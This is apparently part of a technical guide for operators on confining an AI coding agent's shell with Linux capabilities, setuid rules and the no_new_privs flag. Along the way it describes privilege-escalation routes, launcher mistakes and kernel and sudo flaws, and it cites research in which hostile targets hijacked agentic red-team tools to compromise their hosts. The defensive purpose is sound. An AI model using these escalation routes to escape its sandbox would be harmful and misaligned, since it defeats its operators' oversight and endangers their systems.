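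An empty bounding set can prevent some programs from starting, which can make them look broken. Some distributions give `ping` the file capability CAP_NET_RAW, which is bit 13 or `2000` in hexadecimal, and turn on the file's effective bit. In a default container, the bounding set is `a80425fb`, and `2000 & a80425fb` is `2000`, so `ping` starts with the capability it needs. With an empty bounding set the result is 0, and the kernel refuses to start the program, with the error "Operation not permitted". Linux does this because a program of this type does not check its own capabilities and might behave dangerously with fewer than it expects. An agent that sees this error may try to fix it with `sudo` or by reinstalling the package, so the operator should tell it that the restriction is deliberate.

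### Root's files without root's capabilities

In the last row of the table, the process has no capabilities but its effective UID is 0, so it still has the owner's rights to every file that belongs to root.

On the example host, such a process could read `/etc/shadow`, which holds the hashed passwords, and rewrite `/etc/passwd`. It could not read the harness's API key or enter the developer's home directory without an overriding capability. This protection would probably not last, because root also owns the files that control what services with full capabilities run, such as the tables of scheduled jobs. A process that can write those files can make a fully privileged service run a command for it.

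A container usually has no such service, which makes UID 0 without capabilities less dangerous there. The process can still replace programs and settings inside the container and access root's files in mounted host directories. `sudo` would probably stop with an error, because it needs CAP_SETGID to change its supplementary groups, but a simpler set-user-ID program may need no capability to open a file.

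An empty bounding set limits what a process can do as UID 0 but does not stop it from becoming UID 0. The no_new_privs flag prevents this by making the kernel ignore the set-user-ID bit, so it is safer for a launcher to use both.

### When a process changes its UID

A process can also change its UID without running a program, through setuid and related system calls. The kernel then adjusts the capability sets so that older software, which knows only root and non-root, behaves as its authors expected:

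- If at least one of the real, effective and saved UIDs was 0 and all three are now nonzero, the kernel clears the permitted, effective and ambient sets.
- If only the effective UID changes from 0 to nonzero, the kernel clears the effective set and keeps the permitted set.
- If the effective UID changes from nonzero to 0, the kernel copies the permitted set into the effective set.
- If the filesystem UID changes from 0 to nonzero, the kernel removes the capabilities that concern files, such as CAP_CHOWN and CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, from the effective set. It restores those that are still permitted when the filesystem UID returns to 0.

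None of these changes touches the inheritable or the bounding set.

A launcher running as root has to change its real, effective and saved UIDs together before it starts the agent. Suppose it sets only the effective UID to 1003 and then starts the agent's shell. The real UID is still 0, so the root rule for execve fills the shell's permitted set from the bounding set. The effective set stays empty, so checking only CapEff would miss the problem. When Bash starts with different real and effective UIDs, it normally resets the effective UID to the real one. The effective UID is then 0 again, the kernel copies the permitted set into the effective set, and the agent has a root shell.

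### Why the order of the drops matters

Removing a capability from the bounding set requires CAP_SETPCAP. If a root launcher switches to UID 1003 before shrinking the bounding set, it loses CAP_SETPCAP along with its other capabilities, and every later attempt to shrink the set fails. If the launcher doesn't check for the error, the shell still starts with the right UID and no effective capabilities, and the only visible sign of the failure is a CapBnd line that is still full.

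An order that works is:

1. Remove every capability from the bounding set, from 0 up to the number in `/proc/sys/kernel/cap_last_cap`.
2. Set and lock any securebits, which are flags that turn off root's special treatment. This also takes CAP_SETPCAP.
3. Empty the inheritable and ambient sets.
4. Set the group ID and the supplementary groups, which takes CAP_SETGID.
5. Set all three UIDs to 1003, which takes CAP_SETUID.
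6. Clear the permitted and effective sets explicitly, in case a securebit stopped the kernel from doing so.
7. Run the shell.

Steps 4 and 5 still work after step 1. The bounding set takes effect only at execve, so the launcher keeps CAP_SETGID and CAP_SETUID in its permitted and effective sets until it drops them.

This works only within a single process. If a script runs one tool to empty the bounding set and that tool runs a second one to change the UID, the second tool starts with no capabilities (`0 | 0 = 0` under the root rule). It has UID 0 but lacks CAP_SETUID, so the UID change fails. `setpriv`, a standard Linux command, can make all the changes in one process before it runs the agent's command.

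The order also restricts how the harness on the example host can start the shell. The harness runs as UID 1001 and cannot shrink any bounding set, so a sudo rule has to let it run one fixed launcher as root. The launcher makes all the drops and then switches to UID 1003. A rule that only lets the harness run commands as the agent's account is not enough, because `sudo` changes the UID before the command starts, and by then CAP_SETPCAP is gone. Since the launcher is privileged and takes requests from the harness, it should belong to root, accept no UID as an argument and start the shell with a clean environment.

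For the same reason, it is better to set a container's limit from outside. A process that Docker starts with `-u 1000` lacks CAP_SETPCAP, so it cannot empty its own bounding set. A start-up script that begins as root can, because CAP_SETPCAP is among Docker's 14 default capabilities, but `--cap-drop=all` does the same without relying on the script.

A launcher can also keep its permitted capabilities across the UID switch by setting the SECBIT_KEEP_CAPS securebit. The kernel still clears the effective set, so the launcher must raise CAP_SETPCAP again before emptying the bounding set. This gives the same result with more steps, and mainly suits programs that need to keep one capability after the switch.

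### What securebits lock

A thread has four securebits, each with a companion that locks it:

| Flag | Effect when set |
| --- | --- |
| SECBIT_KEEP_CAPS | The thread keeps its permitted set when all its UIDs become nonzero. The kernel clears this flag at every execve. |
| SECBIT_NO_SETUID_FIXUP | The kernel stops adjusting the capability sets when UIDs change between 0 and nonzero. |
| SECBIT_NOROOT | Running a program as UID 0, or running a set-user-ID-root program, no longer grants capabilities automatically. |
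| SECBIT_NO_CAP_AMBIENT_RAISE | The thread can no longer add capabilities to its ambient set. |

Child processes inherit the flags. Changing one takes CAP_SETPCAP, and once a thread has set the lock, not even that capability allows a change.

The Linux man-pages show how to set and lock SECBIT_NOROOT and SECBIT_NO_SETUID_FIXUP, and lock SECBIT_KEEP_CAPS off. After that, a thread and its descendants can gain capabilities only by running a program with file capabilities. With these settings, a set-user-ID-root program in the container with `-u 1000` and the default bounding set would still become UID 0. But the kernel would calculate the program's capabilities from the file's actual capability sets, which are empty, so the result would be 0 instead of `a80425fb`.

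SECBIT_NOROOT adds little if the bounding set is already empty, but it is useful when the agent's task needs a capability that must stay in the set. Suppose the project's test server must listen on port 80, which requires CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE (bit 10, or `400`). The operator leaves only that bit in the bounding set and gives the server's executable the matching file capability. SECBIT_NOROOT then ensures that only this file grants the capability; otherwise, every set-user-ID-root program would also start with `400`.

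Marking the executable with the capability works less well if the server is a script. The kernel uses the capability sets of the executable it loads, which for a Node.js server is `node`, so every script the agent runs with `node` would get the capability too. The ambient set would spread it further, because the shell would pass `400` to every ordinary command it starts. This capability is fairly harmless, but a stronger one would spread the same way. Configuring the test server to use port 8080 removes the need for the capability, and such a change is worth looking for before granting anything.

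SECBIT_NO_SETUID_FIXUP can also prevent a capability drop that a launcher relies on. With the flag set, switching from root to UID 1003 leaves the permitted, effective and ambient sets unchanged. The next execve removes the permitted and effective capabilities but keeps the ambient ones. A launcher that uses the flag and doesn't clear the ambient set can therefore start the agent's shell with capabilities under an ordinary UID.

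### Which drops are final

A process can reverse some of these changes, and the difference matters if the agent's own code runs in the process that made them.

| What the process gives up | How it can come back |
| --- | --- |
| An effective capability | The thread raises it again, as long as it is still permitted |
| A permitted capability | Only by running a program: any program if the UID is 0, otherwise one that is set-user-ID-root or has file capabilities |
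| An inheritable capability | The thread adds it again if it is in the bounding set and is either permitted or the thread holds CAP_SETPCAP |
| An ambient capability | The thread raises it again if it is permitted and inheritable, and SECBIT_NO_CAP_AMBIENT_RAISE is off |
| A capability in the bounding set | It cannot |
| The freedom to change a locked securebit | It cannot |

Clearing only the effective set protects against accidents. A program can keep CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE in its permitted set and raise it for a single operation, so that a bug elsewhere in its code does not bypass file permissions. This does not protect against hostile code in the same process, which can raise the capability with one system call.

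Red Hat writes that processes in a container cannot regain capabilities that the container framework dropped before starting it, even by running a set-user-ID program. This follows from the formulas, provided that the inheritable and ambient sets are empty too. A new user namespace comes with its own full set of capabilities, but these apply only to resources that belong to that namespace.

Dropping capabilities restricts only the thread that drops them and its descendants. Containers that the Docker daemon starts at the agent's request descend from the daemon, so emptying the agent's bounding set does not make its access to the Docker socket safe.

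### Checking a running agent

After a launch in the order above, all five capability lines of the agent's shell should be zero. It is better to read them from `/proc/$$/status`, where the shell replaces `$$` with its own process ID, than from `/proc/self/status`. In `grep Cap /proc/self/status`, "self" is the `grep` process, whose capability sets the kernel recalculated at execve. If a root shell had cleared its permitted set but kept its bounding set, `grep` would show full capabilities while the shell had none. If a faulty launch had left permitted capabilities in a shell under an ordinary UID, `grep` would show zeros and the reader would miss the fault.

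A process's status file describes only its main thread. Other threads can have different capability sets, which appear under `/proc/<pid>/task/<tid>/status`. A harness with many threads should therefore drop privileges in a new child process, before it creates any threads, rather than in one thread of a running program.

Some capability output is easy to misread. An old version of `capsh` prints a bare number for any capability newer than its list of names, as with the 35 and 36 in *Docker Runtime Capabilities*. Kernels before Linux 3.8 displayed nonexistent capabilities as present. CapEff, the line people tend to check first, is zero for any ordinary login. On the example host, it would be zero whether the shell's launcher emptied the bounding set or tried to do so too late.

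## Which capabilities are nearly as powerful as root

Linux has 41 capabilities, and some grant far more power than others. CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE does little more than let a process bind to low-numbered ports, whereas a process with CAP_SYS_MODULE can remove every other limit on the machine. Splitting root's privileges into capabilities limits damage only if a process cannot use one capability to gain the rest, and on an ordinary host many capabilities let it do so.

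### How CAP_SYS_ADMIN became so broad

CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers dozens of loosely related operations. A process that holds it can mount filesystems, change the hostname, turn swap space on and off, create most kinds of namespace and insert characters into someone else's terminal. Some of its powers weaken other limits that an operator relies on. According to Linux man-pages, the holder can change the rules on which devices a control group may use, and suspend the seccomp filter of a process it is tracing. In the formula for file access, F ∧ W ∧ (P ∨ C) ∧ D ∧ M, most capabilities affect only C, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN may also let a process relax F, W and D.

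According to the Linux man-pages, CAP_SYS_ADMIN can plausibly be called "the new root." Kerrisk (2012) used the same phrase as the subtitle of *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, an article on the Linux news site LWN in which he counted how often the kernel's source code uses each capability. In Linux 3.2, CAP_SYS_ADMIN accounted for 451 of 1,167 uses. Device drivers and code for less common processors could have inflated that number, so he left out all drivers and every processor family except x86. CAP_SYS_ADMIN still accounted for 167 of 552 uses, or 30 percent. The comparable share in Linux 2.2, the first version with capabilities, was 16 percent. In an August 2019 comment on the article, he put the share of all uses at just over 45 percent for Linux 5.2, up from 38 percent in 3.2.

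Kerrisk attributes this to a lack of coordination among kernel developers. A developer adds a feature that system administrators will manage, finds little guidance on which capability should control it, and picks CAP_SYS_ADMIN because the name contains "admin". As more operations require CAP_SYS_ADMIN, more programs need it, so it is both one of the most dangerous capabilities and the one a privileged program is most likely to hold.

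Kernel developers have moved some operations into narrower capabilities, such as CAP_SYSLOG, which already existed when Kerrisk wrote, and CAP_BPF, which came later. An operator can therefore grant a program fewer privileges, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN has not become weaker, because older programs that rely on it have to keep working. One reader of Kerrisk's article objected to moving operations into capabilities that already exist, since a container that holds one of them would gain new powers after a kernel upgrade without anybody deciding to grant them. He preferred putting new operations under CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which people already treat as root.

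### From one capability to all the others

In grsecurity's *False Boundaries and Arbitrary Code Execution*, published by January 2011, Brad Spengler, who develops the grsecurity patches for hardening the kernel, examined all 35 capabilities that Linux had at the time. For each one, he looked for a way that a process with a nonzero UID and only that capability could gain full root. He found one for 19 of them. He rated 16 of these routes as generally applicable and the other three (from CAP_FSETID, CAP_SETGID and CAP_IPC_OWNER) as dependent on the particular system.

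Many of the ways to gain root's powers involve files. A process with CAP_CHOWN can make itself the owner of the file that holds the password hashes. CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH lets a process read those hashes and root's SSH keys, although it doesn't let the process change them. Other ways involve processes that already have more rights, which a process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE can control. CAP_SETUID lets a process become UID 0, and the kernel then gives the next program it runs a full set of capabilities because that program runs as root.

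An empty bounding set blocks the last step of the CAP_SETUID route, although the process can still use root's files. It also stops a process with CAP_SETFCAP from gaining capabilities by assigning them to a program file and running it. It doesn't protect against routes through another process, because that process has its own bounding set.

Spengler then checked which services on one of his own machines needed capabilities after they had started. Nine did, including the scheduler cron, the SSH server, the Apache web server and the Postfix mail server, and each needed at least one of the 19. Cron, for example, needs CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETGID because it runs commands as other users. Even if each service had kept only the capabilities it used, all nine would still have had a route to root. This is one machine from about 2011, and some of the nine programs are now rare. Still, the number of capabilities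 removed from a program is a poor measure of its safety if the ones that remain include CAP_SETUID.

### Why the argument applies to agents more than to services

In LWN's discussion of the article (*Spengler*, 2011), readers objected that Spengler assumes the attacker can run any code inside the privileged process, whereas many flaws give an attacker much less. One reader described a service that runs as the unprivileged user `nobody` with CAP_SETUID and has a flaw that lets an attacker choose which file it writes to. If the service ran as root, the attacker could overwrite a system file. Because it runs as `nobody`, the write fails, and the attacker can't use the flaw to make the service change its UID. Another reader concluded that even the 19 capabilities are slightly better than full root, because they turn some break-ins into crashes.

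Serge Hallyn's *CAP_SYS_ADMIN* (2012) adds that a process loses its capabilities when it runs another program, so an attack that only starts a shell does not produce a root shell. Hallyn wrote this before Linux had the ambient capability set.

Neither defence helps much with an agent process. The agent's shell is meant to run arbitrary code, so an attacker does not need to find a flaw that allows it. If the shell holds CAP_SETUID, a script that the model wrote can use it with one system call. Hallyn's point also fails, because to give a capability to ordinary commands that an agent runs under a nonzero UID, the launcher usually has to put it in the ambient set, and then every command gets it.

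Another reply does carry over: the value of a capability depends on what the process can reach. Spengler explicitly left namespaces, SELinux and similar containment out of his analysis. A reader of Kerrisk's article gave some examples. The right to write to a disk is useless if the disk is read-only. CAP_IPC_OWNER, which overrides permissions on certain channels between processes, leads to root only if some privileged process trusts what arrives on such a channel. Listening to network traffic is much more useful when the traffic is unencrypted than when it is SSH.

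Root in a default Docker container normally cannot take over the host, even though 10 of its 14 capabilities are on Spengler's list: CAP_CHOWN, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, CAP_FOWNER, CAP_FSETID, CAP_SETGID, CAP_SETUID, CAP_SETPCAP, CAP_SYS_CHROOT, CAP_MKNOD and CAP_SETFCAP. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE bypasses permissions only on files in the container's own tree. CAP_MKNOD can create a device file for the host's disk, but the control group's device rules block the container from opening it. CAP_SETUID lets a process become any user, but the process-ID namespace prevents it from interfering with host processes.

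A chroot, an older and simpler form of containment, does not have this effect because it changes only which directory a process sees as the root of the file tree. Spengler pointed out in the LWN discussion that a process with CAP_SETUID in a chroot can switch to another user's UID and then trace that user's processes outside the chroot.

An operator can also weaken the container's isolation. If somebody mounts the developer's home directory into the container, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE bypasses the permissions on the SSH keys in it. If the container shares the host's process-ID namespace, its processes can see the host's processes again. For some capabilities, separating files and processes doesn't help. The container and host share a kernel, so CAP_SYS_MODULE in a container without its own user namespace is as dangerous as it is on the host.

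The shell on the example host runs outside any container, under UID 1003, so Spengler's list applies there almost unchanged. An attacker may not need root, since CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH alone lets them read the harness's API key and the repository credentials.

### The capabilities that matter to an agent

Compiling and testing code rarely requires any capability, and a debugger can normally trace a program that the same account has just started. Package managers such as npm and pip can install into the project. A system package manager, however, runs as UID 0 and uses several capabilities because it has to create files owned by root and sometimes by other accounts.

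The last column of the table is based on this usual pattern. Projects vary, so the practical way to check whether one needs a capability is to remove it and run the job again.

| Capability | What it permits | How it can lead to more | Do builds, tests or installs need it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Mounting, most namespaces, device rules and dozens of other operations | The process can mount its own files over trusted programs or relax other limits | Only tests of software that mounts filesystems or runs containers |
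| CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Inspecting and controlling other users' processes | The process can use the rights of any process within its reach | No |
| CAP_SYS_MODULE | Loading and unloading kernel modules | None needed: the module already runs in the kernel | Only tests of kernel modules |
| CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE | Bypassing file permissions | The process can change files that privileged programs trust | System package installs, often |
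| CAP_SETUID | Switching to any UID | The process can become root or the owner of any file | System package installs, if the package manager downloads under a separate account |
| CAP_SETFCAP | Attaching capabilities to executables | A marked program grants them, within the bounding set of whoever runs it | Installs of the few packages that contain such programs, such as `ping` |
| CAP_MKNOD | Creating device files | The process can reach a disk directly, unless device rules refuse | Rarely, as when building operating-system images |
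| CAP_NET_ADMIN | Configuring interfaces, routes and the firewall | The process can redirect traffic and reach more kernel code | Tests of VPN or firewall software |
| CAP_NET_RAW | Sending and receiving raw packets | The process can read or forge traffic in its network namespace | Some network tools, including some versions of `ping` |
| CAP_BPF | Privileged use of BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel | It exposes the code that checks and runs them. With CAP_PERFMON, such programs can read kernel memory | Tests of tracing or networking tools |

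Most of the listed capabilities that an ordinary project might need are for installing system packages. An operator can avoid granting them to the agent by installing the packages while building the container image, then starting the container with no capabilities. If a task needs another package, somebody has to rebuild the image, which is slower than letting the agent install it but avoids giving the agent root in the container.

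Spengler did not count the two network capabilities among his 19, although he thought they would very likely lead to root in practice. An agent could misuse them even without becoming root. Suppose the operator of the example host adds a firewall rule that lets UID 1003 connect only to the proxy. With CAP_NET_ADMIN, the shell could delete the rule. With CAP_NET_RAW, it could bypass the rule, because packets sent through a packet socket do not pass through the usual IP firewall. On the host, CAP_NET_RAW would also let the shell read any unencrypted traffic between the developer's other programs. A container has its own network namespace by default, so a shell inside it could not read most of that traffic.

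### A capability also exposes kernel code

The kernel runs some of its code only for processes that hold a particular capability. A process without that capability cannot reach a flaw in the code. Granting the capability exposes the flaw to the process, even if the flaw is unrelated to the task that required the capability.

A 2026 flaw in the kernel's support for SMC-D illustrates this. SMC-D lets virtual machines on IBM mainframes exchange data through shared memory, and the mainframe's hardware keeps each write inside the receiver's buffer. Recent kernels added a software device that does the same job within one machine. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-72018* (2026), its code copied data without checking that the offset plus the size fitted into the buffer, so a write could run past the end into other kernel memory. The fix adds the check and rejects requests that fail it. OSV's *CVE-2026-72018*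 (2026) lists 6.10 as the first affected kernel version and 6.12.97, 6.18.40 and 7.1.5 as the fixed versions.

Neither record describes in words the privileges an attacker needs. That information comes from XBOW, the company whose automated system found the flaw. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports XBOW's finding that a user with system-wide CAP_NET_ADMIN could become root, starting from an out-of-bounds write of only 16 bytes. XBOW withheld the technical details, so the evidence for the CAP_NET_ADMIN requirement is its own account. Few people had examined the code while it ran only on mainframes, but the new device made it available on ordinary x86 machines.

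The OSV record scores the flaw at 7.8 out of 10 ("high") and lists the privileges an attacker needs as low. Red Hat's *Bug 2516386 (CVE-2026-72018)* (2026) rates it as medium. If XBOW is right about CAP_NET_ADMIN, the lower rating is probably closer for most machines, where no untrusted process has that capability. The higher rating fits a container whose operator added CAP_NET_ADMIN so that an agent could test VPN software. Such a container would have exposed the whole host if it had no user namespace of its own and could reach the device. Dropping CAP_NET_ADMIN would have stopped the attack even before anybody knew about the flaw.

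The flaw XBOW describes requires system-wide CAP_NET_ADMIN, so a process that has the capability only inside its own user namespace would not meet the requirement. Other flaws require less. The Hacker News (2026) describes OVSwrap (CVE-2026-64531), a memory corruption flaw in the kernel part of the virtual network switch Open vSwitch. The researcher Asim Manizada found that an attacker needed no CAP_NET_ADMIN on the host. The rights inside a private namespace were enough on systems where that kernel code was available and ordinary users could create user namespaces. An agent's shell may therefore still be able to exploit a flaw of this type when all five of its capability lines are zero, unless the operator also restricts the creation of user namespaces.

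Confining a capability to a namespace also depends on the kernel checking for it in the right namespace. NVD's *CVE-2026-72051* describes a missing check. A network tunnel can involve two network namespaces, one for its device and one for the tunnel itself. When a process tried to change a certain type of tunnel, the kernel checked for CAP_NET_ADMIN only in the device's namespace. A process with CAP_NET_ADMIN there could change a tunnel that belonged to a namespace where it lacked that capability.

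### When the agent's work does need a capability

An agent that tests network security is one of the few with a real need for CAP_NET_RAW. Its port scanner finds out which services a machine offers, most simply by opening ordinary connections, which requires no capability and is enough for many jobs. Some scans send packets that the scanner builds itself, and those require CAP_NET_RAW.

Such agents are also likely targets, because they connect to machines that somebody hostile may control. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-source tools of this type with default settings, plus any optional sandbox or guardrail. Their attacker controlled only the machine under test and used it to mislead the agent into running the attacker's code. For 10 of the 12 tools, the attacker could then compromise the operator's machine. Three of the 12 had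 no sandbox, so the attacker's code ran directly on the host. The other nine used Docker containers, but the attacker could still compromise the host in seven cases. The researchers blame weak separation between components and violations of least privilege, which is a broader problem than surplus capabilities.

Their remedy assumes that the model will behave "arbitrarily and maliciously" and limits what it can damage. When work needs extra rights, one way to apply that principle is to give them to a separate worker in which the model cannot run arbitrary code. This restores the condition that made the LWN readers' objection valid. An attacker who controls the model does not control the process with the capability and must first find a flaw in it.

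On the example host, the worker could be a small service with its own UID and CAP_NET_RAW as its only capability. The agent's shell, which has no capabilities, sends it an address and a range of ports. The service checks the address against a list of machines the team is allowed to test, builds the scanner's command line itself, runs the scan and returns the result. The agent's account must not be able to change the service, the scanner or the list. Putting the worker in its own network namespace keeps it from reading the harness's and the proxy's traffic.

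Attaching CAP_NET_RAW to the scanner's file would be less work, since the agent could then start the scanner directly and other commands would not get the capability. But the agent would also choose the scanner's options. Nmap, a widely used scanner, can run scripts, so the agent could write one and run it in a process with CAP_NET_RAW. The service prevents this only if it accepts addresses and port numbers and rejects anything the scanner would treat as an option or a file name. The agent loses some flexibility, because a person has to add every new kind of scan to the service before the agent can use it.

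## Set-user-ID programs, setuid(2) and the no_new_privs flag

A process on Linux can change its UID in two ways, both called "setuid". The first is the system call setuid(2), which changes the calling process's UIDs while it keeps running the same code. A launcher that starts as root and switches to UID 1003 uses this call or a similar one. Without CAP_SETUID, a process can only use the call to switch among UIDs it already has. The second is the set-user-ID bit on an executable file. When any user who may execute the file runs it, the kernel changes the process's effective UID to the file owner's, even if the process lacks CAP_SETUID. A launcher therefore has to use the call correctly and then make sure that the bit has no effect on the agent.

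Dennis Ritchie invented the set-user-ID bit, and Bell Laboratories filed a patent application for it in 1973. Programs such as `passwd` still depend on it to give ordinary users a controlled way to change their passwords, which are stored in a file that only root may write. According to the Linux man-pages' *EXECVE(2)*, Linux ignores the bit on scripts, so it works only on compiled programs.

### Why a temporary drop can be reversed

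The kernel uses the effective UID for most permission decisions, but the real and saved UIDs determine what the effective UID can become. Linux man-pages' *setresuid(2)* gives the rule: a process without CAP_SETUID may set each of the three to any value that one of them currently has. If r, e and s are the three UIDs before the call and r', e' and s' the three after it, then

{r', e', s'} ⊆ {r, e, s}

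The set can shrink but never grow, so a UID that is missing from all three cannot come back through these calls. Suppose the agent's shell runs a set-user-ID-root program:

| Step | Real | Effective | Saved | Can it return to UID 0? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The program starts | 1003 | 0 | 0 | It already has UID 0 |
| Temporary drop: `seteuid(1003)` | 1003 | 1003 | 0 | Yes, with `seteuid(0)` |
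| Full drop: `setresuid(1003, 1003, 1003)` | 1003 | 1003 | 1003 | No |

Like clearing only the effective capability set, a temporary drop guards against mistakes but not against hostile code in the same process.

execve always copies the effective UID into the saved UID, so the temporary drop in the table would become permanent at the next execve. If a root launcher changes only its effective UID, however, the program it runs can still regain root, because the real UID stays 0.

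The setuid call is a poor way to drop privileges completely because its effect depends on the caller. According to Linux man-pages' *setuid(2)*, it sets the real, effective and saved UIDs if the caller has CAP_SETUID, and only the effective UID otherwise. Suppose the operator of the example host writes a set-user-ID helper owned by the proxy's account, UID 1002. When the agent runs it, the UIDs are (1003, 1002, 1002). If the helper calls `setuid(1003)` to give up the proxy's rights, the call succeeds but leaves the UIDs at (1003, 1003, 1002). In a set-user-ID-root program, the same call would have set all three to 1003. An attacker who then takes over the helper can switch back to UID 1002 and read the repository credentials.

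### Mistakes in programs that drop privileges

Chen, Wagner and Dean compared these calls on Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD in *Setuid Demystified* (2002). Reading the kernels' source code was slow and error-prone, so they wrote a program that put a process into each possible combination of UIDs, tried each call and recorded the result. Six nonzero UIDs were enough to represent all the others, because a process has three UIDs, a call takes at most three more, and the kernels only compare UIDs with each other and with zero, copy them, or set them to zero.

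The resulting model showed errors in the manuals and in Linux. Red Hat's manual for `setgid` wrongly stated that the kernel checks whether the caller's effective group ID is root's, but the kernel checks the effective user ID. In Linux 2.4.18, a process could change its real, effective and saved UIDs to nonzero values while its filesystem UID, which Linux uses for file permissions, stayed 0. Current man pages state that `setresuid` always sets the filesystem UID to match the effective UID.

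A program can fail to drop privileges without getting an error, as happened twice with the mail program sendmail. Version 8.10.1 was a set-user-ID-root program that called `setuid(getuid())` to return to its caller's UID before doing anything risky. A bug in Linux before 2.2.16 let the caller start it without CAP_SETUID. The call then changed only the effective UID, left 0 in the saved UID, and still returned success. From version 8.12.0, sendmail used the set-group-ID bit to get a special mail group instead of running as root. It tried to drop that group with `setgid(getgid())`, but without root's effective UID, the call left the mail group in the saved group ID. In both cases, an attacker who took over sendmail could restore the privilege. Chen and colleagues recommend `setresuid` and `setresgid`, which explicitly set the real, effective and saved IDs and make either all the requested changes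 or none.

The mistake was still easy to find six years later. The first program that Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner examined in *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity* (2008), the mail server Exim, assumed that setuid would always change all three UIDs.

Ignoring setuid's return value is a separate mistake, which the Linux man-pages call "a grave security error" because the call can fail even for root. From Linux 2.6.0 to 3.0, it failed if the new user already had too many processes. On those kernels, an agent that left many background jobs running could make the launcher's next switch to UID 1003 fail, and a launcher that didn't check would then start the next command as root. Linux 3.1 moved this failure to the following execve because so many programs ignored it. The call can still fail when the kernel is short of memory, or when the UID doesn't exist in the current user namespace,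 which can easily happen in a container whose namespace maps only a few UIDs.

### The order for a launcher

A launcher has to change its groups before its UIDs, because changing groups takes CAP_SETGID and the switch to a nonzero UID normally removes that capability. Chen and colleagues show that a process that does this in the wrong order ends up with an ordinary user's UIDs but keeps group 0 as its saved group ID. Their paper left out supplementary groups, so Tsafrir and colleagues added a step to set them at the start of the sequence, and a full check at the end.

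On the example host, after the launcher has emptied the bounding, inheritable and ambient sets, the rest of the launch looks like this in outline:

```
setgroups(project group only)
setresgid(1003, 1003, 1003)
setresuid(1003, 1003, 1003)
clear the permitted and effective capability sets
read back all IDs and groups; stop if any is wrong
try setresuid(-1, 0, -1); stop if it succeeds
prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0)
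execve(the agent's shell)
```

The launcher also needs to check each call's return value. In the sixth line, where -1 leaves a UID unchanged, the launcher tries to become root again and should fail. Chen and colleagues suggest this kind of test because return values alone would not have revealed the sendmail flaws. Tsafrir and colleagues advise aborting if any step goes wrong, since a half-changed identity is hard to repair safely.

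If the launcher does not call `setgroups` to drop its supplementary groups, the agent may still be able to get root access. The kernel keeps these groups when a process changes its UID or runs another program. If the launcher inherits membership of the `docker` group and does not remove it, the agent's shell has UID 1003 and no capabilities but can still get root access to the host through the Docker daemon.

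Each thread has its own UIDs and capability sets, so the launcher should also change its UIDs while it has only one thread. When a program changes UIDs through the standard C library, the library uses signals to make the other threads change theirs too, but a direct system call changes only the calling thread's UIDs.

### Each set-user-ID-root program is an entry point

A set-user-ID-root program runs with root's rights in an environment that its caller prepared. The caller chooses the arguments, the environment variables, the working directory and which files are already open. For an agent, the caller can be any script the model writes. The program has to handle every combination of these safely, because an attacker can exploit any one that it handles wrongly.

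Linux protects against some of these inputs, and the kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* gives several examples. The dynamic loader, which loads a program's shared libraries, treats environment variables beginning with `LD_` differently for set-user-ID programs. Unprivileged processes may not use chroot to change their root directory, because a set-user-ID program they then started would read a false `/etc/passwd`. The documentation describes these protections as ad hoc fixes, and flaws in two widely installed programs show gaps in them.

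The first program, pkexec, runs commands as root and belongs to polkit, a system service that decides whether ordinary processes may make privileged requests. Qualys' *PwnKit* (2022) reports a memory corruption flaw in pkexec (CVE-2021-4034) and says that every major distribution installed the program by default. The polkit project's fix, *pkexec*, attributes the flaw to incorrect handling of the argument list. According to GCVE's *CVE-2021-4034*, an attacker could craft environment variables that made pkexec run the attacker's code. The attack required a local account and an executable copy of pkexec with its set-user-ID bit set. SecurityWeek's *Polkit Vulnerability Provides Root Privileges on Linux Systems* notes that it worked on default installations of CentOS, Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu, and that the flaw dated from May 2009. GCVE records that attackers have exploited the flaw.

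The sudo flaw, CVE-2025-32463, arose because sudo took configuration from the caller while running with root's rights; it did not involve memory corruption. sudo had a `--chroot` option to run a command under a different root directory. NVD's *CVE-2025-32463* explains that versions before 1.9.17p1 read `/etc/nsswitch.conf` from that directory, which the user could control. This file determines which services a program uses to look up users and hosts. A similar danger led the kernel's developers to forbid chroot to ordinary processes, but in this case sudo itself changed the root directory.

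Withholding sudo rights from the agent's account, as on the example host, would not have helped, because the attacker did not need to be listed in sudo's rules and the account could still start sudo. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-32463* (2025) lists releases 24.04 and 25.04 as fixed and 22.04 and earlier as never affected, so an older sudo was safer in this respect. New features in a set-user-ID program add code that runs with root's rights, even for users who never need those features.

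Binary Defense recommended removing the set-user-ID bit from pkexec until the patch was installed. For an agent process, the no_new_privs flag should have stopped both attacks even before anyone knew about the flaws. This follows from the rules for execve, not from a published test of these two cases. The faulty program would still have started, but with UID 1003, so an attacker would have gained nothing by taking it over. An empty bounding set alone would have given weaker protection, because the attacker would still have become UID 0.

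### What no_new_privs changes

Linux 3.5 introduced the no_new_privs flag in 2012. Any thread can set it on itself without special rights. From then on, execve gives the thread no privilege it could not have used before. The kernel ignores set-user-ID and set-group-ID bits, file capabilities add nothing to the permitted set, and security modules such as SELinux do not relax their rules for the new program. Child processes inherit the flag, execve preserves it, and no process, including one running as root, can clear it.

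A set-user-ID program still runs under the `no_new_privs` flag. `sudo`, for example, starts with the agent's own UID and exits with an error because it isn't running as root. Since Linux 4.10, the `NoNewPrivs` line in `/proc/<pid>/status` shows whether the flag is on, according to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS* (2026).

The example launcher sets the flag last because the unprivileged harness uses `sudo` to start the launcher. If the operator set the flag on the harness, `sudo` would stop working and the harness could no longer start commands under UID 1003. An operator who wants the flag on both can run the launcher as a service that the harness contacts through a socket.

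Security modules can also be a reason to set the flag late. The Linux kernel documentation warns that under no_new_privs they might not tighten their rules at execve either. A launcher that relies on a stricter SELinux domain taking effect when the agent's shell starts should be tested with the flag set to confirm that the domain still applies.

### What it does not stop

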